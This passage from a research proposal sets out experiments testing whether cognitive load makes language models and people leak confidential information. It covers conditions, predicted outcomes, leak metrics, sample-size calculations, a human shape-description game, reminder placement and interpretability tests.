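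When there are no figures, there is no subject to vary, so there are seven kinds of other work and 28 conditions in all. Running each condition with and without written reasoning brings the total to 56.

The sums need to be hard for the particular model being tested. Dai and Fan set some of their second tasks at 60% of what each model could manage alone. A pilot could adjust the sums until the model gets about 80% of them right when it has no questions to answer. The model would need harder sums when it can write out its reasoning. One run also isn't enough. In single runs, one of Dai and Fan's second tasks seemed to cut two models' counting limits by 36% and 28%, but the effect disappeared over five runs.

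The secrets should come in pairs on the same subject, such as a plan to cut a tenth of the staff and a plan to hire a tenth more. Staff figures are then relevant whichever secret the model is given, while parking figures are irrelevant. The model sees the same figures in either case, so an observer can't work out the secret from the figures alone. Most pairs should be harmless, such as whether a surprise party will be on a boat or in a barn, so that the model has no good reason to reveal the secret.

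The experiment could add a condition from Ramnauth and Scassellati, who also told models not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. If an assistant given information about the layoffs becomes more guarded when told not to mention flowers, some of the effect of a confidentiality instruction comes from being given a ban on any subject.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how an assistant that must keep the secret should differ from the same assistant without the figures.

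| Explanation | Figures to ignore | Hard sums about parking | Hard sums about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck or shared capacity | No change | More leaks | More leaks |
| Crosstalk | Little change | Little change | More leaks |
| Dilution of attention | More leaks | No worse than ignoring the figures | No worse than ignoring the figures |
| Ironic effect | No change | More leaks than with no order to hide the secret | More leaks than with no order to hide the secret |
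| Masking | Weaker traces | Weaker traces | Weaker traces |

Holtzman and West suggest that a longer, richer prompt might mask a secret's influence among many others. Masking could cancel out dilution, because extra text may weaken the influence of both the instruction to hide the secret and the secret itself. The condition without that instruction separates the two effects. It has no instruction to dilute, so if traces of the secret get weaker there as the prompt grows, masking is the likelier cause.

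The crosstalk prediction depends on whether a model can keep ignored material from interfering. If staff figures do harm even when the assistant can ignore them, while parking figures don't, that would still be crosstalk, but it wouldn't require load.

Hard sums might also change the answers in ways unrelated to secrecy, for example by making the assistant mention staff numbers more often. Subtracting the change that occurs with no order to hide the secret allows for this:

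cost to secrecy = (R_hard − R_ignored) − (N_hard − N_ignored)

Suppose that giving a model sums to do raises its leak rate from 4% to 9% when it has been told to keep a secret, and from 30% to 35% when it hasn't. Both rates rose by five percentage points, so on that scale the load did not weaken secrecy. But the first rate more than doubled while the second rose by only a sixth, so someone comparing ratios would conclude that it did. The researchers have to choose the scale before they see the data.

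### Measuring a leak

The first outcome is the share of texts that contain a literal disclosure. A program can flag obvious wording, and two people who don't know which condition each text came from can then check the flagged texts and a random sample of the rest. Texts from models that never learned the secret show how often the same words turn up by chance.

Forced-choice accuracy measures traces of a secret in the assistant's answers. An observer sees answers from two copies of the assistant, one told about cuts and the other about hiring, and picks the one told about the cuts. The same observer should judge every condition, since some observers are better readers than others, and should see each pair of texts in both orders. In the single-order trials that Holtzman and West examined, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 72% of the time. The two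 orders should count as one trial, and no text should appear in more than one pair.

Avoidance can push accuracy below 50%, and accuracy can average 50% across secrets that leak in opposite directions. To handle both problems, the researchers can use half of the texts about each secret to learn which way it leaks and the other half to measure how much it leaks.

Information in bits takes account of how sure the observer is:

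information = log₂ K + the average of log₂ q

K is the number of equally likely secrets, and q is the probability that the observer assigned to the true one. With two possible secrets, an observer who is always 80% sure and is right 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per choice. One who is equally accurate but always 99% sure scores −0.34, which is worse than the 0 scored by assigning each secret a 50% probability. The formula also works with more than two secrets. A random four-digit PIN, which Bhardwaj and colleagues used, contains 13.3 bits.

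Their method also gives the best possible observer when the model's weights are public. The experimenter puts each candidate secret into the prompt in turn and calculates how likely the model was to write the observed text. Then

q(secret) = P(text, given that secret) ÷ the sum of P(text, given each candidate)

This measure picks up shifts in wording that no colleague would notice, so it reflects how much information the text contains rather than how much a reader would learn. It is simplest to use when the model does no hidden reasoning, because otherwise the text also depends on that reasoning, and the experimenter would have to average over it.

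### How many secrets does it take?

The usual calculation for comparing two percentages, which the software described in *evalci* (2026) can do, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 70% correct from 75%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 trials per condition

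Literal disclosures are rarer and need more. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 texts per condition.

These numbers assume independent trials. If a model always gives away "violin" and never gives away "invoice", another hundred stories about violins would teach us almost nothing about how it treats secrets in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the margin of error that accounts for related questions. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation.

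For planning, a simpler formula is enough. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives it as

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of trials for each pair of secrets, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same pair. The number of trials needed is 1,250 times the design effect. The table assumes ρ = 0.1, which a pilot would have to check.

| Trials per pair of secrets | Design effect | Trials needed per condition | Pairs of secrets needed |
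|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,750 | 350 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 4,250 | 170 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 13,625 | 137 |

With only 15 pairs, the trials would provide no more information than 150 independent ones (15 ÷ 0.1), however many texts the model wrote. Five trials for each of 350 pairs is a reasonable compromise. Over 28 conditions that makes 49,000 trials, or 98,000 short texts, for each model and reasoning setting, which a program can run unattended.

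The true requirement may be lower because every pair of secrets appears in every condition. If one secret is always easier to guess than another, that difference cancels out in comparisons between conditions, leaving only the variation between secrets in the effect of load. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends simulation to find the power of such repeated-measures designs. It also warns that a common way of modelling clusters can give an estimate of zero clustering when clustering exists. Resampling whole pairs of secrets, as *evalci* does with clusters in general, avoids that problem.

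With 28 conditions there are 378 possible comparisons, of which about 19 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The researchers should therefore name a few in advance. Four would cover most of the table of predictions: figures to ignore versus no figures, hard sums versus figures to ignore, staff versus parking, and, under hard sums, an order to keep the secret versus no order.

The experiment should include models of several sizes, because Fairoze and colleagues found that more capable models leaked more. But a few models can't support a claim about models in general. *GYROval* puts the minimum for reliable standard errors at about 50 clusters, and a study that treats 11 to 20 models as its clusters gets false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%.

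### The same game for people and models

The game with hidden shapes is a better choice for testing people, who can't write thousands of answers and rarely have a layoff to hide. A round takes seconds, and leaks are easy to count. Damen and colleagues had each pair play 40 rounds with four shapes on a table. A model could play from a written list that marks which shape the listener can't see.

The speaker would hear a few single-digit numbers before each round and either ignore them, repeat the last one or add them to a running total. Emura and Sugawara used only single-digit sums with people because they judged anything longer too hard. The numbers could resemble the secret, such as the side lengths of the shapes in centimetres, or be unrelated to it, such as the minutes until a bus. Half the speakers could have a notepad for the total, as a rough equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

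Each speaker would play some rounds with an order to conceal the shape and some without. After each description, the listener would guess whether the hidden shape was larger or smaller than the one described, giving a forced-choice score that the experimenters can compare with the models'. The new question is whether adding numbers enlarges the backfire reported in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*.

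The rewards for secrecy should be the same under every load, because Wardlow Lane and Liersch found that speakers leaked more when offered money to keep a shape secret.

Clustering is an even bigger problem with people. In Damen and colleagues' first experiment, speakers normally used the revealing adjective in 50% of descriptions, but in only 29% when they first had to say which shapes they themselves could see. Each group produced about 1,200 descriptions. If those had been independent, the difference would have been about ten standard errors. But each group had only 30 speakers, most of whom described every shape the same way throughout, and the difference was not significant.

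The sample size should therefore count speakers. Suppose the change in a speaker's leak rate between ignoring the numbers and adding them varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Detecting an average change of five points would take

n = 7.84 × (25 ÷ 5)² = 196 speakers

This is about twice as many as in either of Damen and colleagues' experiments. Speakers who never vary their descriptions would reduce the average change, so it would help to vary the displays enough to break such habits.

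### Making the comparison fair

A model that can keep a secret might still fail the game because it misreads the list of shapes. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people often get instructions, practice and attention checks, while models get no preparation. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites evidence that a test's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities. Having to write a number after every answer could be one such demand.

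The mismatch can also favour the model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how people and models reason about other minds, gave both the same instructions but showed only the models a history of earlier outcomes. In the shapes game, people and models should get the same practice rounds and feedback. Because models can reread earlier rounds that people remember imperfectly, models should play once with the full record and once with only the current round.

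Before the main test, each player should show that they can describe a shape well enough for a partner to find it. Experimenters should not then exclude anyone for getting the sums wrong, because a player may neglect the sums to protect the secret. They should report scores for both the sums and secret-keeping to capture that trade-off.

Even if load makes both people and models leak more, they may leak for different reasons. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with published human data on a range of tasks, warns that two groups can show an effect in the same direction without making the same errors. It also found that larger models weren't consistently closer to people. A stricter test is whether the displays that cause the most leaks in people also cause the most in models.

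The researchers could judge that by splitting the speakers at random into two halves and correlating the halves' leak rates across displays. If the halves correlate at 0.9 and people correlate with a model at 0.3, the model leaks on different displays than people do. If the halves correlate at only 0.35, a correlation of 0.3 with the model is about as high as anyone could expect.

### Early and late reminders

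A reminder is easy to add, but its best position depends on why secrets get out. Mittal added a heading at the start of the prompt and a reminder at the end together, so it isn't clear which improved compliance.

A better test would use four versions of the prompt: the heading alone, the late reminder alone, both, and neither. A neutral sentence of the same length would replace any missing heading or reminder, and the rest of the prompt would stay the same. Each version would be run both with figures to ignore and with hard sums to do. If the instruction has lost influence because it is far back in the prompt, a late reminder should help even when the model can ignore the figures. If hard sums interfere with the check, a late reminder should help less while the model is doing them.

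For people, the early reminder would come at the start of the game and the late one just before each description. If busy speakers forget to check, the late reminder should help them most when they are adding numbers. Lu and colleagues' results with a phishing reminder fit this prediction, but Damen and colleagues' reminders made no reliable difference for speakers who had nothing to conceal.

Experiments should also test the reminder's wording by comparing one that names the layoffs with one that doesn't. If only the reminder that names them makes the secret easier to guess, the effect comes from naming the secret rather than from being reminded.

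These experiments will work only if the model sometimes leaks. In Mittal's tests, models already obeyed bans on particular words almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement. Researchers should use a pilot to choose questions and secrets that produce some leaks before any reminder is given.

### Looking inside the model

Outcomes alone can't show that two systems fail for the same reason. Researchers can examine the inside of a model whose weights are public and change one part at a time.

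The first internal test would use probes to look for an ironic effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent sign of one, but suggest that harder or longer tasks might bring it out. A fair test would compare "don't think about the layoffs" with "think about the layoffs", with and without hard sums. It would read the vectors while the model answers the colleague's questions rather than at the end of the prompt, where the wording differs.

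Next, the researchers would use half of the secrets to find the attention heads that carry a secret into the answers, then disable those heads and test the model on the other half. For comparison, they would disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. They would also test a prompt that mentions the layoffs without forbidding the model to disclose them, a control missing from the similar test by Mann and colleagues.

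If some attention heads act like Wegner's monitor, they both keep the secret active and help catch it before the model states it. Disabling them should weaken the traces but increase literal disclosures. If the traces weaken and disclosures don't increase, the heads were probably only copying the secret forward. The model must also still answer sensibly and do its sums, since a broken model may leak less simply by writing nonsense.

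To test dilution, the researchers would raise the attention scores of the confidentiality instruction until it gets as large a share of attention as it does without the figures. If leaks return to their earlier level, dilution caused the increase. To test crosstalk, they would replace the model's vectors for the staff figures with those for the parking figures. The numbers are the same, so the model should still get the sums right. If leaks fall, the subject of the figures was causing them. Repeating the replacement one layer at a time would show where the two subjects mix.

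A measure of internal load would also be useful. The existing one, from Gupta and colleagues, is a small network trained to detect heavily loaded prompts from a model's activity before it answers. It separated prompts with a second task from those without one almost perfectly. A simpler classifier did too, so both may have detected the text of the second task rather than the load. A better test would check whether the network's score predicts leaks among prompts with the same instructions and equally hard sums.

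Nobody can make such precise changes in a person. The closest substitute is to measure how quickly speakers recognise words related to the secret while they are busy. This would show whether the secret is more active, but not what keeps it active.

### Results that would refute the parallel

The human effect has to be established first. If speakers don't leak more when adding numbers than when ignoring them, there is no human effect for models to share, and any harm to models' secret-keeping needs a separate explanation.

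If people do leak more, the parallel fails for any model that shows no such effect. A non-significant result isn't enough to show that a model has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Researchers have to show that any effect is too small to matter. With accuracy around 70%, ruling out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction takes about 1,440 independent trials per condition. With five trials per pair of secrets and ρ = 0.1, that means just over 400 pairs.

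The parallel would also fail if models leaked as much when given figures to ignore as when given hard sums to do, while people leaked only when they had to add. Both could still leak on a busy afternoon, but the model would leak because of the amount of text, so shortening the text would help it, whereas the employee would need less work.

Varying the subject of the sums could also refute the parallel. If sums about the secret's subject cause extra leaks in models but not in people, crosstalk may explain the models' leaks but not the human ones. The reverse result would count equally against the parallel.

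The results would be hardest to interpret if people and models both leaked more when adding numbers, leaked on the same displays and benefited from the same reminders. If restoring the instruction's share of attention then stopped all the extra leaks in models, the parallel could be used to predict when secrets leak but not to explain why, unless experiments on people found that busy speakers also lose track of the instruction.
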